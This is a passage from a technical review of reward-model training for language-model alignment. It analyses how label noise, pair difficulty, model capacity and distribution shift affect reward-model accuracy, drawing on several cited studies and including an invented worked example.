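These results are also weak evidence about learning to judge hard pairs. Training a model to reproduce the preferred response doesn't use the rejected one, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. A preferred response can be worth imitating even if the rejected one was just as good.

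### The case for large, consistent differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, support dropping close pairs because of label noise rather than limited model capacity. They trained an explicit reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the rewards it gave the two responses, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences.

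GPT-4's judgements suggest many of the close pairs were ambiguous or mislabelled. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original label on fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest margins and 83% in the fifth with the largest.

Reward models trained on the selected pairs were no more accurate on held-out pairs than models trained on all the data. They gave higher probabilities to the labelled winners, which Lin and colleagues call better calibrated accuracy. But if the number of correct rankings stays the same, a higher average probability may only mean that the model has learned to give wider margins.

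The policies trained against these reward models did improve. Their win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose as follows:

| Model | All pairs | Largest margins | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

The smallest model did best with the least data, as in the Qwen experiment. But these models come from different families, and Lin and colleagues used the test results to choose the best share of data for each model.

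Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. A single label counts as certain even if people would prefer the winner only with probability $p$, and they calculate the resulting error in the loss. If $p$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, the squared error for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\, m^2$$

The conclusion that larger margins mean smaller errors is based on only the first factor. The whole expression is zero for an exact tie, 0.04 at a margin of 0.5, 0.07 at 1 and 0.02 at 3. By this measure, pairs with moderate margins produce the largest errors, and near-ties produce small ones.

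### Do the measures of difficulty agree?

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for different things.

| Method | Which pairs count as hard | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Those with a high DPO loss when held out | Drops them |
| Qi and colleagues | Those with a small or negative implicit reward gap | Trains only on them |
| Pang and colleagues | Those with similar ratings from an AI judge | Imitates the preferred response |
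| Lin and colleagues | Those with a small explicit reward margin | Drops them |

A correctly labelled pair that the model can't judge may have a large rating margin, whereas a near-tie has a small one. For example, if one worked solution is right and the other is wrong, a strong judge will rate them far apart even if a small model can't tell which is right.

The evidence is mixed on whether validation loss and rating margin agree as measures of difficulty. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into three levels by validation loss and found no significant difference in margin between the levels, whether ArmoRM or GPT-4 supplied the scores. Pang and colleagues used validation losses from the same project and report a clear positive correlation between loss and rating margin. Taken literally, this means that pairs with wide margins are harder to learn, which contradicts their conclusion that the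 two measures agree, so they may have reversed one of the scales.

A third study, *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), found that the source of the reward matters more than the size of the model. On UltraFeedback, implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with margins from an external reward model. Deng and colleagues selected pairs with large margins on both measures, arguing that this protects against wrong labels. Training on the best 10% raised AlpacaEval win rates by 3 to 8 points over training on all the data.

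That directly conflicts with Qi and colleagues, who chose the 10% of UltraFeedback with the smallest implicit gaps. Training on this subset gave a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, the same as training on the full data, while a random 10% gave 17.5%. Much of UltraFeedback may be redundant for DPO, in which case a small subset can do well even if its selection rule is wrong.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to reconcile the two. A large external margin suggests that the label is clear, and a small implicit margin suggests that the model hasn't learned the preference yet. They therefore score each pair by the first minus the second:

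$$M = |r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)| - |\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)|$$

Here $r$ is the external reward and $\hat r$ the implicit one. The absolute values guard against label errors. In one UltraFeedback example, the external reward was 6.2 higher for the wrong answer, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the right one. Taking absolute values lowers the pair's score from 11.7, which would make it look very valuable, to 0.7, which is below average.

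Choosing the top 40% of pairs by this score produced better policies than choosing by either margin alone, with both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A clearly labelled pair that the model can't learn to judge would also score highly. If such pairs were common and very harmful, this method should have done badly, so the result is some evidence that limited capacity doesn't have a large effect in models of this size.

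Margins also leave out how relevant a pair is to the test. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Margins alone didn't explain the differences in accuracy, but how well the training pairs connected to the test distribution helped explain them. A hard prompt doesn't imply a hard pair, either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests that challenging instructions produce stronger alignment, because most prompts in popular DPO datasets are of medium or high difficulty, but a pair with a difficult prompt can still be easy if one of the answers is nonsense.

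### Size, knowledge and what a reward can express

"Capacity" can mean three things, each with a different remedy. The most literal is model size. A small network may be unable to represent the features that distinguish two responses, and a larger network trained on the same text could learn them.

Missing knowledge is another limit. A model trained on almost no Filipino text can't judge a translation into Filipino, but a model of the same size trained on more Filipino text might be able to. Size and knowledge are hard to separate in the Qwen experiment because larger models usually retain more of their training data. The results on Chinese legal tasks suggest that knowledge can matter by itself, since reward models built on Qwen and Llama differed by 7 points although both had 8 billion parameters.

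Finally, a reward function may be unable to express the preference. Suppose one user ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that such preferences can arise for a group even if every individual is consistent. It favours models that predict the result of each comparison directly, which can represent cycles because they don't give each response a score.

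*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a set of preferences exactly if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, each preference has log odds of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the sum is 2.08 and the preferences fail this test. When that happens, a fitted reward model may even reverse the ranking that people would reach after careful thought. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good reward either, because preferences with a consistent bias towards familiar formats also pass.

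The problem grows with the number of responses. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the preference probabilities among $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ free values, but the Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$. For ten responses, the preference probabilities have 45 free values and the model has 9.

DPO adds another restriction, because its reward must come from the probabilities of a particular language model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that if the model can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest one it can, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. This approximation can reverse some preferences, or even leave the policy with a lower average reward than it had before training. Correctly labelled pairs could therefore do harm in DPO by shifting the approximation away from rankings that the model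 already had right. The paper notes that the average reward can't fall in this way with a separately trained reward model, so the DPO results should be applied to explicit reward models with caution. A larger language model can express more reward functions and so may reduce this problem, but a single score can't represent circular preferences at any model size.

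## How do the three sources interact?

Two sources of error interact when the harm from one depends on the other. Suppose wrong labels lower a reward model's accuracy by 2 points on familiar prompts but by 6 points on new ones. The interaction between label noise and distribution shift is then 4 points. Experiments suggest that labels are less reliable on hard pairs. Results conflict on whether distribution shift does more harm when labels are noisier or the model is larger, and no experiment has varied all three sources separately.

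### Why hard pairs are both useful and risky

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Li and colleagues argue that every choice of training pairs involves a trade-off. Annotators rarely mislabel easy pairs, in which one response is clearly better, and a reward model learns them quickly. But a policy in training writes many responses that differ only slightly, and easy pairs don't teach the reward model to rank those. Hard pairs cover more of what the policy will write, but they have more wrong labels and are harder to learn. Dropping hard pairs should therefore reduce label noise and capacity problems but worsen distribution shift.

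Li and colleagues tested the link between difficulty and noise on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The people who labelled the pairs had recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers used 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels. As human confidence fell, the AI annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the human label less often. So did a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and trained on AI labels.

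The size of this effect is uncertain, because people probably also make more mistakes when they are unsure. Suppose the AI annotator is right about 90% of pairs whatever the human's confidence, while the human labels are wrong on 5% of the confident pairs and 30% of the unsure ones. Agreement would fall from 86% to 66% with no change in the AI annotator's accuracy. Many of the unsure pairs are also probably near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm.

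Even if hard pairs were no noisier than easy ones, it would take more labels to overcome the noise. Suppose a clean label favours the better response with probability $P$, and labels flip at a rate $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,(2P-1)^2}$$

Lowering $P$ from 0.9 to 0.6 multiplies the number of labels needed by 16, and raising the flip rate from 5% to 25% multiplies it by 3.2. A pair that is closer and noisier by these amounts therefore needs about 52 times as many labels.

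Experiments also suggest that noisy labels do more harm when good and bad responses are hard to tell apart. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) used artificial data with an adjustable gap between good and bad responses. With moderate noise, models did nearly as well as without it if the gap was large, but otherwise they needed many more samples. Aouad and colleagues likewise proved that their scaling law holds for noisy labels only with more comparisons than for clean ones. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random grades, accuracy fell most on RewardBench's reasoning and hard chat sections. This result is weaker because their reasoning scores were erratic.

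### Do larger models withstand more noise?

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained two reward models on versions of HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. Halving the average margin took 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so size may not be the reason. Ranking accuracy was less affected than the margins, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

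The same experiment suggests that noisy labels make reward models rely more on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves the labels with no information. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, so the true increase could be smaller or larger. If noise does have this effect, it would do the most harm on prompts that call for short answers, and the problem might not show up in accuracy on familiar prompts.

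### Training on easy pairs first

Li and colleagues keep the hard pairs but train on them last. Their method works as follows:

1. Given a prompt, a language model writes some responses freely. It writes others under an instruction to be good (for example, harmless) or bad.
2. Contrastive pairs match an instructed good response with an instructed bad one. These are the easiest pairs.
3. Bridging pairs match a free response with an instructed bad one, or an instructed good response with a free one. These are of medium difficulty.
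4. Random pairs match two free responses. These are usually the hardest, and the AI annotator labels them.
5. The reward model trains on the contrastive pairs, then on the two kinds of bridging pairs, and finally on the random pairs. Each of these four stages uses a quarter of the prompts.

The instructions determine the labels in the first three stages, so only a quarter of the pairs need an AI annotator. To check the assumed labels, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the bridging pairs. It preferred the response labelled worse in 11% to 15% of pairs when Gemma 2B wrote the responses, 4% to 9% with Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 3% with Qwen 2.5 32B. A weaker model follows the instructions less well, so its preference data is noisier.

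They then trained policies against the reward models. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with the base model's. The table gives the win rates on harmlessness. Conventional RLAIF uses only random pairs, and the other three columns use the mixture of pairs described above.

| Base model | Conventional RLAIF | Hard to easy | Stages in random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
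| Gemma 2B | 83% | 82% | 85% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91% | 89% | 90% | 96% |

Training from easy pairs to hard ones beat conventional RLAIF by 4 to 9 points on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. Reversing the order lowered the Llama policy's harmlessness win rate from 93% to 80%, below that of conventional RLAIF. The mixture of pairs alone therefore does not explain the gain.

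But the stages also differ in how closely their responses resemble what the policy writes when reinforcement learning begins. The random pairs are the most similar, because they contain no instructed responses. Training from easy to hard therefore ends on text like the policy's own, while training from hard to easy ends on deliberately bad responses, which the policy would seldom write. If the last stage influences a reward model most, distribution shift alone could explain the result. A run with all the pairs mixed together would help to test this, but the random-order version shuffles only whole stages.

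The main measure is also indirect, since GPT-4o judged the policies and not the reward models. Li and colleagues separately report how often the two smaller reward models agreed with human labels:

| Base model | Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Contrastive pairs only | 61% | 67% | 72% |
| Gemma 2B | Conventional RLAIF | 59% | 69% | 71% |
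| Gemma 2B | Easy to hard | 68% | 72% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive pairs only | 65% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | Conventional RLAIF | 71% | 76% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | Easy to hard | 77% | 81% | 89% |

The curriculum raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points over conventional RLAIF, and on summaries the gain was largest where human confidence was low. These accuracy figures are better evidence about reward models than the policies' win rates, but they don't measure transfer from one dataset to another. The 89% accuracy on summaries is well above the agreement between people in the projects that Casper and colleagues cite, so the labels in this test may have been unusually clear.

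The first two rows for each model are a rough test of capacity, because they compare clean, easy (contrastive) pairs with noisier, harder ones. If capacity matters, the smaller model, Gemma, should gain more from the easy pairs. It did on harmlessness and summarisation, where the easy pairs were slightly better for Gemma and clearly worse for Llama. On helpfulness the pattern was reversed, though the differences were only 1 or 2 points.

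Another baseline isolates the effect of label noise more cleanly because it uses the same kind of pairs as conventional RLAIF but an older labelling method, in which the AI annotator follows a randomly chosen written principle. With Llama, this baseline's harmlessness accuracy was 57%, compared with 71% for conventional RLAIF. Better labels can therefore matter more than the order of the pairs. Li and colleagues say they can't yet explain how label noise and difficult pairs contribute to their gains.

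### Sorting hard pairs or leaving them out

Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Leaving out the hard pairs helped a lot, and sorting the rest made little difference. When they trained from easy to hard, performance dropped once training reached the hardest pairs, whereas Li and colleagues' best curriculum ends with the hardest pairs.

The two studies tested different things. Gao and colleagues did not try training from hard examples to easy ones, and Li and colleagues did not try removing only the last stage.

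The two studies' results are closer where their tests are more alike. Li and colleagues also took the random pairs used in conventional RLAIF and sorted them by reward margin, starting with the widest. Across the three tasks and three base models, this raised the win rate by an average of about 3 points when the reward model in training supplied the margins, and by about 1 point when a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model did. Both gains were much smaller than the 13-point difference between the best and worst order of stages. Sorting pairs of the same kind seems to have a modest effect in both studies.

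"Hard" also means different things in the two studies. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss, which puts many mislabelled pairs at the top. A random pair in *Curriculum-RLAIF* is two freely generated responses to a prompt, and some of these are easy to tell apart. Both studies could be right if moderately hard pairs help and the hardest ones do harm. Removing the random pairs with the highest validation loss from the last stage of the curriculum would test this.

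Another difference is that DPO trains the policy directly on the last pairs, whereas *Curriculum-RLAIF* uses them only to train a reward model that later scores the policy's outputs. The hardest pairs could therefore do more damage in DPO.

### Labels from a weaker model

One model's limited capacity can cause noise in the labels used to train another. This happens in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model (the student) learns from labels supplied by a weaker one (the teacher). Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully judge.

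Le and colleagues studied such training in May 2026. They split each of six preference datasets in half and trained a teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on the original labels of one half. The teacher then estimated, for each pair in the other half, the probability that one response was better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on these estimates, then tested both models, without further training, on the same dataset and two others.

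They conclude that students can look successful on familiar data and still fail to transfer. This is one of the worst cases, with Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | Labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1 billion | Original | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Student, 8 billion | Teacher's | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Reference model, 8 billion | Original | 79.3% | 61.0% |

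The student scored higher than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. Compared with the reference model, training on the teacher's labels lowered the student's score by 3.6 points on familiar data and 6.6 points on new data. In this case noise and shift do interact, adding 3 points to the loss on new data.

On average, however, they hardly interact. Across all the models and datasets, training on the teacher's labels lowered performance by 1.01 points on familiar data and 1.15 points on new data. Models trained on the original labels already lost 5.2 points on new data, so most of the loss there does not come from the teacher.

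The students also did better on new data than the paper's conclusion suggests, beating their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers. Their average lead, calculated from the reported results, was 2.4 points on new datasets and 1.2 points on familiar ones. Reward models do worse when moved to another dataset, no matter who supplies the labels.

This is still a weak test of whether heavier noise would interact with shift. The teachers' labels did little harm even on familiar data, where 5 of the 12 students matched or beat the reference model. The teachers also gave probabilities, so an uncertain teacher could avoid committing to a wrong answer, which a person who has to choose one response can't do.

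### Keeping the student close to its starting point

The remedy that Le and colleagues propose is called ANCHOR. They suspect that training on weak labels replaces some of the student's general knowledge with features specific to the training data. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the student from before training, and penalise the student for moving its hidden representations away from the copy's:

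$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_1, y_2\}} \frac{1}{T_y\, d} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\lVert h_t(x,y) - h^{0}_t(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the loss on the teacher's labels, $h_t$ and $h^0_t$ are the last-layer representations of the student and the copy at token $t$, $T_y$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $d$ is the number of values in each representation. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The smallest of the three settings tested, 0.0001, worked best. The penalty added about 14% to training time in a representative run.

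In the HelpSteer3 example above, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%. But when Qwen students trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered their accuracy on Anthropic's data from 59.4% to 56.8%. Over all the tests, it added 1.1 points on familiar data and 0.9 points on new data, so it doesn't specifically improve transfer. Le and colleagues don't compare ANCHOR with an anchored model trained on the original labels, so it's unclear whether ANCHOR protects the student from the teacher's mistakes or is a good way to train any reward model, like the text loss that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024.

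### When the labeller faces unfamiliar data

The teachers in that study labelled the same kind of data they had trained on. Annotators often have to label data unlike what they learned from, and this distribution shift directly causes label noise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

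They showed this by training a weak model on ordinary photographs, using it to label photographs distorted in 19 ways, and training a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model was less accurate than the weak model for 11 of the 19 distortions, though it was more accurate when the photographs were undistorted. The accuracy of 20 weak models that differed only in their random starting points also varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

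Jeon and colleagues use this variation in their remedy, RAVEN, which has several teachers. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, and then learns how much weight to give each teacher. Like *Curriculum-RLAIF*, RAVEN starts with easy examples because their labels are more likely to be right.

They also applied RAVEN to preferences. In one test, they trained small models on helpfulness comparisons, had them label harmlessness pairs, and used those labels to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference tasks. That figure compares policies, as judged by GPT-4o, and doesn't measure how many labels the small models got wrong. The clearest evidence that distribution shift creates label noise therefore comes from the image experiments.

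### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

Similar effects had appeared in simulated control tasks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied tasks such as reaching for a target with a jointed arm and feeding a patient with a spoon. Because each task has a known true reward, the researchers could label pairs of recorded runs correctly, train a small reward model on them, and measure how well a policy trained against that model performed on the true reward.

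With 52,326 correctly labelled pairs, the feeding reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly. But the policy trained against it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the reward model's accuracy was 96.6%, but the policy trained against it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

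To find out how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, Tien and colleagues used a measure called the EPIC distance.

### The EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training a policy. Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. In a control task, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. A developer can add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to this reward, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a run, the bonuses cancel out except for a part that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

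EPIC first removes such bonuses by converting each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$.

The second step measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of state changes, called the coverage distribution:

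$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward is lost by optimising the learned one. But the limit is useful only if the coverage distribution includes the situations that the optimised policies reach. A small distance on the training data therefore guarantees little about a policy that reaches situations outside that data.

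Later work found other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the first step uses the learned reward in situations outside its training data, where its values may be wrong. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this kind is "sound", because a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

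### Larger networks and noisy labels in the control tasks

Tien and colleagues computed the reward model's distance from the true reward on both its training data and the data the policy produced. In the table, the first two rows differ in network size, and the last two differ in the reward models' labels.

| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
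| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data but much further from it on the policy's data. Converted back to correlations, the figures are 0.91 and 0 for the larger network and 0.89 and 0.28 for the smaller one. Larger networks also tended to lead the policy further from the training data, though not in every comparison. But in the feeding task with the most data, extra capacity steadily improved the policy.

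In the 2022 overoptimisation experiments with language models, larger reward models did less damage. Pretraining is one possible reason these results differ from those for the control networks. A larger language model usually starts with more knowledge that helps it judge unfamiliar text. The control networks started from random weights, so extra size may have helped them mainly to fit the training data.

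Noise had a similar but much smaller effect on the distances. The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data and further from it on the policy's data. All four distances correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. The match on the training data may have been better because the noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs received more mixed labels than clear ones. The mix of labels carries information about how much better one run is than the other, which perfectly consistent labels leave out.

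This kind of noise changed fewer than 3% of the labels and left test accuracy high, but it made the policies much worse, by more than we would expect from these distances. In one comparison, adding more noisy data made the policy even worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed almost the same.

One experiment in the feeding task varied both label noise and the presence of irrelevant inputs, such as the robot's joint angles. Noisy labels raised the KL divergence between the training data and the policy's data from 4.7 to 13.2 with the irrelevant inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Noise therefore caused more shift when the reward model had more misleading features to learn from. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, however, noise slightly reduced the shift.

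### Which interactions have experiments shown?

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one source while holding the other fixed, and most of the studies above did not do this.

| Sources | What experiments have found | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and difficulty | AI annotators agree less with people on pairs that people were unsure about | A wrong label on a hard pair harms a language reward model more than one on an easy pair |
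| Noise and model size | The larger of two quite different reward models kept its margins under more noise | Size was the reason |
| Noise and shift | Unfamiliar images made a weak labeller's labels less useful; noise usually increased the shift in control tasks; a weak teacher's labels cost language reward models about the same on familiar and new data | Heavier noise would cost language reward models more on new data |
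| Model size and shift | A larger network did worse on the policy's data in a control task, but larger language reward models did better | Pretraining explains the difference |
| All three | No direct test | Training from easy to hard works because it balances all three |

A direct test would train a small and a large reward model on both clean and noisy labels, then measure all four models on familiar and new prompts. Le and colleagues come closest, because they compare two sets of labels on both familiar and new data. Repeating their experiment with student models of a second size would also test the effect of capacity.

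## Which measurements tell the three sources apart on a new set of prompts?

The most reliable way to tell the three sources apart is to remove them one at a time and measure how much accuracy the reward model gains on the new prompts. A developer can train on pairs from the new prompts to remove distribution shift, correct the labels to remove noise, or train a larger model to add capacity. Other measurements take less work, but most of them give similar results whichever source is causing the errors.

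### Why a high loss doesn't identify the source

The loss on a pair doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a reward model scores the labelled loser of a new pair 1 higher than the labelled winner, which gives a loss of 1.31. The label may be wrong and the model's ranking right, the prompt may be unlike anything in the training data, or the comparison may depend on algebra that a model of this size can't learn to follow. It may also be that the two responses are about equally good and the annotator happened to pick the one the model scored lower.

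Researchers have attributed similar signals to different causes. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) averaged the probability that a model gave each example's label during training, and took a low average as a sign of a labelling error. Gao and colleagues took a high loss on held-out pairs as a sign that the pairs were beyond the model's capacity. A model that gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 on that pair, so the same pair could count as mislabelled in the first study and too hard in the second.

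A model's confidence also can't show by itself whether a pair is difficult or mislabelled. *CAMEL* (2026) measures how much more probability a language model assigns to one verdict on a pair than to the other. Accuracy rose steadily with this margin on code, mathematics and general preference data, so the paper treats the margin as a reliable sign of a pair's difficulty. But accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's labels, so it would also be lowest at small margins if annotators made most of their mistakes on close pairs.

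### Relabelling a sample to measure noise

To measure label noise, a developer can draw a random sample of pairs and ask several careful annotators to judge each one without seeing the original label. Relabelling pairs from the new prompts shows how many test labels are wrong and how accurate the reward model is against the corrected labels. To measure how much wrong labels harmed the model's training, the developer also has to correct some training labels, then train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels for the same pairs.

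These measurements mainly require annotators' time. If three annotators each spend five minutes on a pair, 500 test pairs take 125 hours and 5,000 training pairs take 1,250 hours.

Relabelling can mislead if it discards the pairs that annotators disagree about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with written reasons for each preference, left out pairs whose average rating was close to zero, such as those where two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. This makes sense for training data, but it makes a test set easier. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 65%, and annotators are split on a fifth of the pairs, where the model is right half the time. Dropping those pairs raises its accuracy to 69%. It is better to keep them and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

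Relabelling can also underestimate the noise if the careful annotators share a bias with the original ones. And if they follow different instructions, they will change some labels that were correct under the original instructions.

### Training on the new prompts to measure shift

To measure distribution shift, a developer can train a second model of the same size on an equal number of pairs from the new prompts, then test both models on held-out pairs from those prompts. If the second model is much more accurate, the original was large enough to judge many of the pairs it got wrong, but its training data hadn't prepared it for them. Clymer and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that their models' failures didn't come from a lack of ability.

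This is often the most expensive of the three interventions, because it needs a whole training set of new labels. A developer with only 5,000 labelled pairs from the new prompts can instead compare two models trained on 5,000 pairs each. Much smaller sets may not work, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

The gain combines the effects of several kinds of shift, since the new pairs may have different prompts, responses and judges. Having the same annotators label both training sets under the same instructions removes most of the difference between judges.

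The comparison can even make shift look helpful if the new training pairs are worse. Le and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on two harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. On PKU-SafeRLHF's own test pairs, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 85.9% and the one trained on RAIL scored 93.6%, although RAIL supplied less than a third as many training pairs. With 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 89.3% and 96.5%. A developer who attributed the difference to shift would conclude that shift had improved the model by 7 or 8 points. It's unclear why training on the matching data did worse, but noisier training labels or less informative pairs could explain it.

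### Training a larger model to measure capacity

To measure the effect of limited capacity, a developer can train a larger model on the same pairs. This needs more computing power but no new labels. The larger model should come from the same family, and the developer should tune the learning rate for each size, since a poorly trained large model would hide a real limit in the smaller model's capacity.

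A larger reward model may be more accurate on the new prompts even if the smaller one has enough capacity. Larger models have usually learned more in pretraining and may generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, so if both were trained on the source data, the smaller one might only have lacked suitable training data. The comparison is more informative after both have trained on corrected pairs from the new prompts, because any remaining gap is harder to attribute to shift or noise.

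### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reward model agrees with 62% of the labels on a new set of prompts. Careful annotators find that 10% of these labels are wrong, independently of the model's own errors. Its true accuracy is therefore

$$a = \frac{0.62 - 0.10}{1 - 2 \times 0.10} = 65\%$$

The 3-point gap between 62% and 65% is an error in the test, so it doesn't count as a loss caused by noise. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. The model's true accuracy would be 52% if it had made the same mistake as the annotators on every wrong label, and 72% if it had avoided all of those mistakes. Scoring the model on the corrected labels avoids this assumption.

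The developer then removes the three sources in turn and tests each new model on the corrected labels:

| Reward model | Accuracy on new prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | – |
| Trained on corrected source labels | 69% | 4 points (noise) |
| Trained on corrected pairs from the new prompts | 80% | 11 points (shift) |
| Larger model, same pairs as the row above | 88% | 8 points (capacity) |

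This leaves 12 points unexplained. Some of the remaining errors may be on pairs that even the larger model can't learn to judge, and others may come from too few training pairs. Near-ties also lower the model's score if every test pair must have a winner.

### Why the order matters, and what eight models add

The gains of 4, 11 and 8 points depend on the order of the steps. To see this, the developer trains a model for every combination of prompts, labels and model size, which makes eight models. The four accuracies from the example are among these invented results:

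| Training prompts | Training labels | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Original | 65% | 67% |
| Source | Corrected | 69% | 74% |
| New | Original | 75% | 81% |
| New | Corrected | 80% | 88% |

Every route from 65% to 88% adds up to 23 points but divides them differently:

| Order of changes | Noise | Shift | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, prompts, size | 4 | 11 | 8 |
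| Labels, size, prompts | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Prompts, labels, size | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Prompts, size, labels | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Size, labels, prompts | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Size, prompts, labels | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Average | 5.7 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

Switching to the larger model first gains only 2 points, because noisy labels and the wrong prompts limit what it can learn, so a developer who started there could underestimate the effect of capacity. Switching last gains 8 points, which is the better measure of capacity, because a pair is beyond a model's capacity only if the model can't learn to judge it from suitable data. The average gain from each change over all orders, known as the Shapley value, is a fair way to divide the total, but it doesn't correspond to any particular decision. To decide what to do next, the developer needs the gain from each change to the current model, which is 4 points for labels, 10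 for prompts and 2 for size.

The eight results also show how the three sources interact. With corrected labels, the larger model adds 5 points after training on the source prompts and 8 after training on the new ones, so capacity and shift interact by 3 points. After training on the source prompts, correcting the labels adds 4 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger, so noise and capacity also interact by 3 points. For the smaller model, correcting the labels adds 4 points after training on the source prompts and 5 after training on the new ones, so noise and shift barely interact for that model.

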